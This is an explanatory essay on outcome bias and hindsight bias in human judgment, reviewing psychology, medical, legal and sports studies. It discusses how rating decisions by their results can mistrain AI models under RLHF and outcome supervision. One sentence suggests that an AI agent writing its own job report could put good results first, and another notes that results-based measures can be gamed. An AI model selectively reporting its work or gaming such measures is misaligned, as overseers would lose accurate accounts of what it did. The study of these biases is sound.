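# Do human raters grade the decision or its result, and which should AI models learn from?

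## Good decisions, good results and how models are graded

Decision quality is how good a choice was, given what the decision maker knew or could have found out at the time. The outcome, or result, is what happened afterwards, including any part due to luck. The difference matters because developers train AI models partly on ratings of the models' behaviour and partly on results directly. If raters confuse decision quality with outcome, a model can learn the wrong habit.

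Suppose two assistants, either people or software, are each asked to change a shop's live customer database. The first runs the change immediately, without a backup, and it works. The second makes a backup, tests the change on a copy, finds no fault and runs it on the live database. That afternoon a disk fails, and the second shop loses the orders that came in after the backup. At closing time the first database works and the second is missing orders, but anyone comparing the two jobs would probably still prefer the second assistant for their own data.

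An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an untested change of this kind wrecks the table one time in twenty, and rebuilding the table without a backup takes 400 hours. Skipping the backup and test then loses an average of 20 hours per job (400 divided by 20), while doing them takes two hours and catches the fault. Disk failures are rare enough to leave both figures almost unchanged. Doing the backup and test therefore saves about 18 hours on average, even though 19 out of 20 jobs end well without them. It was still the better choice on the afternoon the disk failed.

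### Four combinations of decision and result

Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker sort such cases in a two-by-two matrix, which the investment strategist Mauboussin, in *More Than You Know*, reproduces for investors. With the database jobs filled in, it looks like this:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved success: backup and test, and the change works | Bad break: backup and test, and a disk fails |
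| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: no backup, and the change works | Poetic justice: no backup, and the change wrecks the table |

Deserved success and poetic justice are easy to grade because the decision and the result get the same grade, but in bad breaks and dumb luck the two grades differ. If the shop's owner reprimands the careful assistant for the lost orders, the assistant may skip the two hours of precautions next time. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary whom Mauboussin quotes, warned that judging on results alone deters people from taking risks that the right decision may require.

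Dumb luck is the reverse case, a bad decision that turns out well. Mauboussin retells a story about a Las Vegas blackjack player who asked for another card while holding seventeen. Roughly nine cards in thirteen would have put him over twenty-one and lost him the hand. The dealer turned up a four, which made twenty-one, and congratulated him. Mark Otto, a retired government statistician, argues in Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026) that dumb luck does the most damage of the four, because people reward it before they notice the flaw in the decision.

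It can be hard to tell which row a case belongs in, even when the whole story is known. Otto's column describes a dry year in managing duck hunting, when a statistical model prescribed a liberal hunting season although duck counts were low. The technical team adopted the prescription to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system. It later learned that none of the regulatory teams had taken the full season they were offered. Otto leaves open whether the technical team decided well or got lucky.

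### What the decision maker knew and what the judge knows

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, divide information about possible results and their odds into three classes, according to who has it. Joint information is what the decision maker knew at the time and the judge also knows. For example, both the assistant and the shop's owner know that the database is live and that untested changes go wrong about one time in twenty. Judge information is what only the judge knows, such as that the disk failed at three o'clock. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew. For example, the careless assistant may have noticed while logging in that the hosting company had copied the entire database an hour earlier, and never mentioned it. Skipping the backup would then have been a much better decision than it looks to the owner.

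Baron and Hershey argue that information that arrives only after a choice is irrelevant to the choice's quality, because nobody could have used it to give advice beforehand. They cite the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who treated every real decision as a bet and said that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The result can still be a clue to what the decision maker knew, and a judge who knows little else may have to rely on it. In their experiments, Baron and Hershey removed the need for that clue by telling raters everything relevant that the decision maker had known. The ratings still went up after a good result and down after a bad one, an effect called outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found the same effect using one of their surgery cases. Hindsight bias is a separate error in judging the odds. Once the disk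 has failed, for example, the failure seems more foreseeable than it was.

Decision quality also depends on what the decision maker could have found out. An assistant who never looked for an existing backup isn't excused by not knowing about it if looking would have taken a minute. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* lists gathering the relevant information as one of six things a good decision needs. A judge therefore has to estimate what a reasonable search would have turned up and how much effort it would have taken, and two fair-minded judges can disagree about that even when neither knows the result.

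### From a rating to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to behave in ways that raters prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect preferences by showing a rater two responses to the same request and having the rater pick the better one or score each. The rater can be a person or another language model prompted to act as judge. Developers use many such judgments to fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra output that produces one number. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

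In the last step, the developers train the policy, the model whose behaviour they want to change. The policy makes many attempts at a set of tasks, the reward model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Lambert gives the core of the adjustment as the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make an action more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the action was. A positive number makes the action more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

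The simplest version of the algorithm applies one score for the whole attempt to every action in it. A high score for the careless database job therefore makes all of its actions more likely, including running the change without a backup, and a low score for the careful job makes backups less likely. If the rater scored the jobs by their results, the model learns the wrong lesson about backups, the only choice on which the two jobs differ.

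Repetition removes some of this error because careless jobs fail more often, but how much it removes depends on the failure rate and the number of jobs. If one careless job in twenty fails, the chance that twenty in a row all succeed is about 36 per cent (0.95^20), and a developer with only that sample would see two hours saved per job and no harm. A pass-or-fail score adds another distortion because it gives losing a table that takes 400 hours to rebuild the same weight as a fault that takes ten minutes to fix.

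RLHF once dominated the training that follows a model's initial training on text, but according to Lambert it is now one component among several. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program instead of a rater checks a result, such as the final answer to a maths problem. Models today therefore learn from both raters' judgments and results.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

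Outcome supervision trains a model on a score for the final result only, while process supervision trains it on scores for the steps or decisions that led to that result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates process supervision with a school problem, which is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. In a sound solution, the numerator is x, the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 becomes 5x = 6x − 14, and the answer is 14. Outcome supervision compares the last line with the known answer. For process supervision, people marked each line positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for lines that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful.

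Now suppose a model makes a sign error and writes 5x = 6x + 14, which gives −14. The model remarks that a numerator ought to be positive, drops the minus sign and answers 14. Outcome supervision gives the solution full marks because the final answer is correct, while process supervision marks it down at the line with the sign error. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic answer-checking misgrades solutions like this, in which faulty reasoning reaches the right answer by dumb luck.

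Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people check the reasoning behind their models' correct answers. The best model trained directly against final answers made at least one reasoning mistake in 12.4 per cent of these solutions, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best process-based method. They paid special attention to these errors for safety reasons, since checking final answers filters out bad reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer.

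The same contrast applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. For the database job, outcome supervision might check the next morning whether the table opens with every record in place, which would pass the careless assistant and fail the careful one. Process supervision would score the search for an existing backup, the copy, the test and the final command separately. It would mark down the careless assistant for running an untested change but wouldn't penalize the careful one for the disk. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use several software tools in a row, argues that step-level feedback could be especially useful here, because the environment responds to each action and the next step depends on that response.

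### Two distinctions that share the same words

Writers on AI training use "outcome" and "process" for two different contrasts, and often merge them. One is whether a grade covers a whole answer or a single step. The other is whether the grade is based on what happened afterwards or on what the decision maker could have known at the time.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines the terms by how much of a run each grade covers. Outcome supervision means one total score for a complete run, and the paper includes RLHF in this category because raters typically compare whole responses. If an owner reads the careful assistant's entire log, discounts the disk failure as bad luck and gives the job one high mark, that is outcome supervision by this definition, even though the mark doesn't depend on the outcome.

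Ought (2022), an AI research organisation, focused instead on whether people judge actions before seeing their results. At the process-based end of its spectrum, a system imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who evaluates them with the help of AI tools. In the middle of the spectrum, people choose actions in advance, and a predictor of long-term results picks among those that look about equally good. But Ought also defined process-based systems by "direct supervision of reasoning steps", so its use of "process-based" covers both judging actions in advance and supervising the reasoning behind them.

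A developer can grade a single step by its result. In one method, which Lambert describes, the developer stops a model partway through a task, lets it finish many times from that point, and labels the step by the share of attempts that succeed. If an assistant has just decided against a backup, about 19 continuations in 20 will end well, so the decision scores 0.95. Averaging over continuations removes some of the luck of a single run, but the label still measures what tends to happen next, so a wrong step that the model usually manages to repair will also score well. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly objects that such estimates can drift away from the correctness of the step itself.

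Human labels for steps can also mix the decision with its result. Uesato and colleagues showed their raters the reference solution and asked them to find the first major mistake. Major mistakes included any step the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. A rater applying that definition is partly judging the step and partly predicting where it leads.

### Two questions about raters and models

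Grading single steps instead of whole answers is therefore not enough to keep luck out of the grades, which raises two questions. The first is which of the raters' tendencies the policy learns. A rater's occasional carelessness may average out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that most raters share, such as marking down whoever was on duty when the disk failed, will not average out in the same way. Whether the policy learns that bias depends on what the raters saw, what the reward model could infer from their choices, and whether the policy can act on it.

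The other question is which kind of judgment better conveys what people want from a capable agent. Ought argued for supervising the process because it works for long tasks whose results nobody can yet observe, and because it leaves no measure of results for a system to game. Mauboussin also puts process first, but grants that results are what ultimately matter and are typically easier to assess objectively. Another reason to use results is that raters can only approve what they understand. An owner who has never lost a database may see a two-hour backup as wasted time, and a record of which jobs ended in a wrecked table would correct that view.

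## How knowing the result changes the rating of a decision

Researchers can measure how much a result sways a rating by describing the same decision twice and changing only how it turned out. Baron and Hershey published five experiments using this method in 1988. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons with doctors, evaluators who had money at stake, and professional basketball coaches, using game records for the coaches.

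### The heart-surgery case

Baron and Hershey's first case concerns a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Baron and Hershey chose the 8 per cent figure after pilot work because it made the decision look difficult.

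Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical cases, with matching versions of a case placed far apart in the list. Ratings ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded the students to rate the decision itself, "the quality of thinking that went into it".

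The physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. These are the averages for all seven pairs that differed only in the result:

| Decision | After success | After failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
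| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ordering a test too inaccurate to affect treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Choosing between two equally good tests (result: disease A) | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
| Choosing between two equally good tests (result: disease B) | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

Success raised a decision's rating by 0.70 points on average. The 20 students made 140 comparisons between a successful and a failed version of the same decision. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3 per cent, the failed version higher in 9.3 per cent, and the two equally in 46.4 per cent. The effect did not appear for the inaccurate test.

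Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven rated successes significantly higher than failures. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but they rated successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher. The group was very small, and Baron and Hershey returned to the question in a later experiment.

### Gambles, competence and handing over the decision

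A student rating a medical case might suspect, despite the instructions, that a physician whose patient died had missed a warning sign. That suspicion makes less sense when the patient makes the decision. The effect was smaller in those cases but still present, at 0.48 points.

To remove the doubt altogether, Baron and Hershey switched to gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated choices such as one between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. The gamble is worth $240 on average. A man who took it got an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four pairs of this kind, the average rating was 9.9 points higher after a win than after a loss.

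Ratings depended even on the result of the option the man had turned down. His decision to take the certain $200 was rated 15.1 on average if he then learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won.

Another experiment tested whether the result of a decision also changes how people rate the person who made it. Twenty-nine people rated physicians' decisions and then predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if to help patients choose a doctor. The instructions said that hospital staff the physician hadn't chosen performed the operation, and that nobody could have discovered any more information. Baron and Hershey also left out the ratings of anyone who said that results should count. A good result still added 2.9 points to the decision's rating on the 60-point scale and 3.4 points to predicted competence. The effects were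 small, and in 62 per cent of pairs the competence rating didn't change. Many of the people who said results shouldn't affect their ratings admitted afterwards that they probably had.

In the last experiment, 111 students in Baron's own course on decision making each imagined that a classmate was choosing gambles for both of them. The classmate drew a card from one of two decks, and a red card won each of them $20. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black, and the other had an unknown share of red. After the first draw, the classmate switched decks and drew again. The students then said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices, and how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to allow it.

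Baron and Hershey designed the experiment so that in half the cases the loser had decided better than the winner. A red card from the mystery deck suggests that the deck holds many red cards, so a classmate who draws red and wins should stay with it, while one who draws black should switch. Since every classmate switched, those who started with the mystery deck and lost made the better second choice. The students still trusted the winners more. Of the 29 who read about a classmate winning with the mystery deck, 13 became more willing to hand over the decision and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about a classmate losing with it, three became more willing and 12 less. The pattern was similar but weaker when the classmate started with the ordinary deck. Across all four versions, 67 of the 111 students didn't change their answer, and many wrote that everything was luck.

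### One result per rater

Each student in the deck experiment saw only one result, whereas everyone in the earlier experiments rated both versions of a case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) applied the single-result design to the heart-surgery case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They recruited 692 people online and registered their predictions and analysis plan in advance. Each person read one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed.

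The physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, and the patient's averaged 1.76 after success and 0.90 after failure. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients. Psychologists conventionally call a d above 0.8 large. The two studies' designs are so different that their d values are hard to compare, but both used the same seven-point scale, so the gaps between success and failure can be compared in points. The gap grew from 0.90 in 1988 to 1.36 for physicians, and from 0.25 to 0.86 for patients.

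Memory probably explains part of the increase. Many of the 1988 students said they remembered their rating of the earlier version and repeated it. Someone who sees both versions can also notice that only the ending differs, and correct for it. Someone who sees only one version has no earlier rating to repeat and isn't shown how else the case could have ended.

The 2023 study also differed from the original in using only one of its scenarios and in requiring participants to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they rated anything. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this question may have drawn attention to the result and enlarged the effect.

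People who rate AI agents usually see only one result of a set of choices, and not how the same choices could have ended differently. This is true even when a rater compares two attempts, as with the careful and careless database jobs, because each attempt involves different choices. The larger 2023 figures are therefore probably the better guide to rating work, although participants in both studies were judging people, and raters may react differently to software.

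The two studies found very different views on whether the result of a decision should count when people rate it. In 1988, seven of eight students said that it should not. In 2023, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that the result should definitely count, and only 44 people answered that it should not. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). The effect size was d = 0.64, but with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.

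So most of the 2023 participants were not breaking a rule they accepted. Many raters may understand the job differently from a developer who wants them to rate decision quality. Even so, only about one in six participants mentioned the result when explaining their rating. Exploratory analysis also found no sign that participants' views on whether results should count accounted for the result's effect on ratings.

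### Experts judging their own field

Students and online participants may rely on the result because they know little about surgery. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether 112 practising anaesthesiologists would do the same. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed the patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

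Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The pattern was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient in the study had come to some harm, so these shifts came from differences in how severe the harm was.

In a talk that Cooper summarises in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cheney added that each reviewer saw only one version of a case. Cheney also described a related study in which pairs of reviewers agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary, but fairly well when it was permanent. They may have agreed more about the permanent injuries because they shared a tendency to condemn care that ended in one. Developers of AI models who judge the quality of ratings by how often raters agree could mistake a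 shared bias for accuracy, since raters who all follow the result will agree with one another.

None of these studies had a group that was told no result, so they can't show whether good results raise ratings or bad ones lower them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, included one. They asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to judge four cases, each with a good result, a bad result or none. These are the percentages of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the cases:

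| Case, with the quality of care the researchers had assigned | Bad result | No result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44 | 84 | 88 |
| Trauma (below average) | 9 | 31 | 43 |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5 | 8 | 24 |

In the well-managed abdominal case, nearly all the change in ratings came from the bad result, while in the badly managed chest-pain case, most of it came from the good result. This is partly because a high rating has little room to rise and one near zero has little room to fall. In these cases, results distorted ratings most when they did not match the quality of care. In the fourth case, an excellently treated headache, the result made no difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest this was because all the doctors recognised the bad result as a rare event.

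Years of experience made no difference to the bias in the Dutch study, but Yashiki (2025), which studied how luck affects managers' evaluations of workers, found that the bias shrank with experience. Aiyer and colleagues also cite a 2019 study suggesting that seniority weakens it among doctors.

Teaching others to decide well doesn't seem to remove the effect either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam to mark six diagnostic decisions out of 10. In one, a trainee assumed that a breathless patient had pneumonia, prescribed antibiotics and never considered a blood clot in the lung. All the supervisors read about the same oversight, but half read that the patient recovered and half that the patient got worse because of an undiagnosed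 clot.

Across the six cases, marks averaged 6.26 after good results and 5.25 after bad ones. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so a bad result moved the average mark from a pass to a fail. Supervisors also wrote more criticism after bad results. Yet about 97 per cent of their comments concerned the diagnostic process, not the result, and when they marked the trainee again after writing the comments, the marks barely changed. A written explanation that discusses only the decision is therefore poor evidence that the result didn't affect the score. Van Sassen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors found twice as many errors in identical diagnostic work when they knew that the diagnosis had turned out wrong.

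### Evaluators with money at stake

Questionnaire ratings cost people nothing, and they might take more care if mistakes cost them money. In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) had students play a game for real money. One player started with $7 and won another $6 if a simulated die landed on 1. A helper with $13 could buy up to four more winning numbers for the player, at 50 cents each. The player always saw how many the helper had bought, and could then punish the helper by paying 25 cents for each dollar taken away, up to $4.

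Once the helper had bought the numbers, the roll was pure luck. Players who saw the roll before deciding on a punishment took away $0.36 less for each extra number the helper had bought and $0.67 less if the roll won, so they gave a lucky roll nearly as much credit as two purchased numbers. Players who had to decide before seeing the roll took away $0.57 less for each number bought. This suggests that knowing the result made players less responsive to what the helper had done, although the difference between $0.36 and $0.57 was only weakly significant (p = 0.08).

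A player who has just missed out on $6 may punish the helper out of disappointment. Brownback and Kuhn therefore let 99 outsiders, recruited online and with no money riding on the roll, pay to punish. The outsiders punished less overall than the players, but in both groups luck changed punishment as much as a change of 1.4 standard deviations in the number of winning numbers bought.

People in this game had money at stake, but they weren't paid for accuracy because no punishment was right or wrong. In a further stage, another 100 outsiders saw one round and guessed how many numbers that helper had bought on average over the whole session, with a $1 bonus for guesses within 0.1 of the truth. The roll gave no information about the helper's purchases, but a winning roll still raised the average guess by 0.16. That was the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation in the helper's purchases,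 far less than the 1.4 for punishments. The bonus may have reduced the effect of luck, but guessing is also a different task from punishing, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the bonus helped.

*Good decision vs. good results* (2021) found a similar pattern in financial decisions. In three experiments, people made risky investments for someone else, and random results strongly affected how the investors were evaluated and paid.

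### Coaches after narrow wins and losses

Professional sport allows a test outside the laboratory, where expert decision makers face high stakes and get constant feedback. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price studied how basketball coaches judge their own choices. Their data covered more than 20,000 National Basketball Association games, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*.

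The economists focused on close games because a team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one. If coaches responded only to how well the team had played, they would change the starting line-up about equally often after either result. BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again* reports that coaches changed it after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The economists estimated that the hasty changes led to more losses. Coaches also reacted to losses that everyone had expected. *Replication: Do coaches stick with what barely worked?* (2023) found the same jump between narrow wins and narrow losses, and an earlier working paper by Lefgren and colleagues found similar behaviour among professional football coaches.

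Opponents' free-throw shooting isolates luck more cleanly in the basketball study, because a coach can't control it. When opponents made 80 per cent of their free throws instead of 70, the coach was half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game, according to Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014). A small effect is to be expected, since a few extra points seldom decide a game. A changed line-up is also not quite a rating, because a coach who thinks the old line-up was right may still change it to satisfy the owner or the fans.

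### Why the result affects the rating

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people overapply a useful rule of thumb, which is to treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. The rule is reasonable when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, but people who have learned it, perhaps by watching others get punished for bad results, keep applying it when they have all the facts. Some may also doubt that they have all the facts. Brownback and Kuhn's guessing stage fits this account, because people treated the roll as evidence of how generous the helper usually was, even though they could see what the helper had bought. Their results are harder to explain by disappointment, because outsiders with nothing to gain or lose from the roll also reacted to it.

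A result may also change which arguments come to mind. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death becomes the obvious argument against operating, and it stays prominent even if the rater tries to judge the case afresh. Baron and Hershey tested this with 41 people, who rated both the decisions and the importance of considerations such as the chance that the operation would kill the patient. Considerations in favour of the choice gained importance after a success when physicians decided about surgery, but not when patients decided or when the decision was about tests. Good results still raised the ratings of all three kinds of decision. The findings for the gambles were similarly mixed, so a shift of attention explains at most part of the effect.

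Some people seem to think of luck as a personal quality. One participant wrote that a good result shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions", and another credited doctors with a degree of intuition. It would then make sense to prefer a lucky doctor next time. Baron and Hershey didn't test this explanation directly.

Raters may also be influenced by what they think other people would have chosen, which the 1988 experiments didn't measure. Aiyer and colleagues found that people who read that the operation had succeeded were slightly more likely to think that most patients or physicians would have made the same choice. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15 per cent of the result's effect on ratings, a figure the researchers say needs replication.

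In most of Baron and Hershey's surgery cases and gambles, the raters knew the odds. Raters of real work usually have to estimate the odds, and knowing the result distorts that estimate too.

### How people adapt to being judged by results

People who expect others to judge them by results change their behaviour. In another version of Brownback and Kuhn's game, helpers could decide whether to show the player the roll before the player chose a punishment. They revealed 85 per cent of winning rolls but 46 per cent of losing ones, and when revealing a win cost 25 cents, 64 per cent paid. Showing a win reduced the punishment by about 44 cents. An AI agent that writes its own report on a finished job has a similar opportunity to put good results first.

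Anticipating the result can affect the decision itself. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons argue that people prefer choices they expect to feel good about afterwards, and that they feel better about having spent money if they then succeed, even if the money made no difference. Across nine experiments, they found evidence that people will pay more to raise a chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent than from 10 to 20 per cent, though both add ten percentage points. In their model, willingness to pay is a weighted average of the value of the improvement and the value of the final chance. With a $10 prize and a weight of 20 per cent on the final chance, someone would pay $2.60 for the first improvement (0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9) and $1.20 for the second (0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2). Each improvement is worth $1, so this person overpays by $1.60 when success was already likely and by $0.20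 when it was unlikely.

In a model by the economist Loewenfeld, evaluators also set the rewards. Those who are swayed by results can end up rewarding people for choosing the option the evaluators themselves like least, if that option is the most likely to produce the best result on any given occasion. Skipping the precautions in the database example is such an option, because it usually turns out better.

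## How knowing the result makes it seem foreseeable

Baron and Hershey's raters knew the odds of the heart operation and still rated the decision lower when the patient died. A shop owner whose disk has failed doesn't know the odds and must estimate how likely the failure looked beforehand.

Hindsight bias raises the owner's estimate of how likely the failure was, so the assistant appears to have missed something obvious, and the owner marks the job down for carelessness. This can happen even when the owner sincerely tries to ignore the result and judge the decision by its odds, as a fair rater should, because the owner gets the odds wrong.

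### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard way of measuring this effect in 1975. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003), students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups read an extra sentence saying how the campaign had ended, with a different ending for each group. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings in the light of the description. These are the average estimates, in per cent, from one version of the experiment:

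| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Only the first ending was true. The false endings also gained probability, so clues in the description to what really happened can't have caused the shift.

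Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. The estimated odds roughly doubled, and they rose most for endings that the uninformed students had thought unlikely. This is a problem for anyone rating careful decision makers, because their failures are often unlikely outcomes.

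The ending also changed which facts seemed important to the students. All of them read that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, they rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 if they had read that the British won, 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won and 4.28 if they had read no ending. Someone reading an AI agent's log after a failure might similarly pick out a line as a warning, though nothing marked it as important at the time.

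In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points too high on average, which was not significantly different from the original 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known what happened. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. This task is the closest to a rater's job, because a rater has to work out how a situation looked to somebody else.

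Asking people what they expected at the time doesn't solve the problem, because they misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

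Fischhoff favors the explanation that people immediately fit the result into everything else they know about the event. This feels so natural that they may not notice their view has changed, and those who do notice still have to reconstruct their earlier view. Fischhoff also suggests that people may reason backwards from the result, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit doesn't see the wrong turnings they could have taken from the entrance.

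### How large the shift usually is

Fischhoff's groups were small, with about 20 people for each ending. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the result gives a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, described the overall effect as small, with a correlation of 0.17. The two analyses nearly agree, since that correlation is equivalent to a d of about 0.35 if the groups are equal in size.

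Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories. Rating an agent's work is more like judging a case history, so 0.39 may be a little high for that purpose. They also found that effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment that asks people to ignore the ending and found an effect of d = 0.60 with 890 participants. FORRT's public record of replications lists this success and two failures, from 2024 and 2025, under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The failures are weaker evidence than the pooled studies, but they are a reason not to expect the same shift with every task and group of raters.

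### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

Courts routinely make this kind of judgment. In US law, defendants are usually negligent if they failed to take reasonable care, given what they knew or should have known before the accident. Under a formula by the judge Learned Hand, a precaution was required if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. A jury may have documents showing B and L, but it often has to estimate P after the accident has happened.

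In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect on 76 Stanford students using a 30-minute recording and slides. The city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator to watch it through the winter, when ice or debris might lodge under the bridge and flood the land upstream. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million. The instructions therefore said that the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

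One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other group heard essentially the same witnesses at a trial. In their version, the city had hired nobody, a barge had jammed under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. They had to judge the probability from what the city knew when it decided.

Twenty-four per cent of the committee members wanted to hire the operator, while 57.7 per cent of the jurors held the city liable for not having hired one. Another group of jurors heard the judge warn that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of all the ways the event could have happened differently or not at all. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine a winter without a flood. In this group, 56.0 per cent held the city liable, so the warning made almost no difference. But with about 25 students in each group,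 the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some jurors may have blamed the city first and then chosen a probability above 10 per cent to match. Jurors who held the city liable put the yearly chance of a flood at 17.8 per cent on average, only slightly above the 15.9 per cent given by committee members who wanted an operator. Those who decided the other way gave about 7 per cent in both settings. The gap between the groups could also exist partly because committee members underestimated the chance of a disaster that had not yet happened.

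Hastie and colleagues found a similar gap in another legal experiment in 1999. According to The Jury Expert, 33 per cent of people judging in advance said a railway company should not be allowed to operate. Among people who knew a train had then crashed and spilled toxins, 67 per cent called the company's actions negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski argue that people who expect such verdicts will spend more on precautions than the risks justify.

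### From probability to negligence to blame

Much of the extra blame for a bad result may arise because the result makes the decision look careless. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, tested this with a story used in earlier research. A man named Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs, takes a gun or a baseball bat and kills someone he believes is a burglar. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend. Three hundred people rated, from 0 to 10, how negligent, blameworthy and wrong Garmess was and how severe a sentence he deserved.

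When the victim was the boyfriend, ratings of deserved punishment were 2.00 points higher. In a mediation analysis, higher negligence ratings accounted for 1.66 of those points, 1.55 points of the 1.76-point increase in wrongness, and more than all of the 1.12-point increase in blame. That is, among people who thought Garmess equally negligent, those who read about the boyfriend blamed Garmess slightly less.

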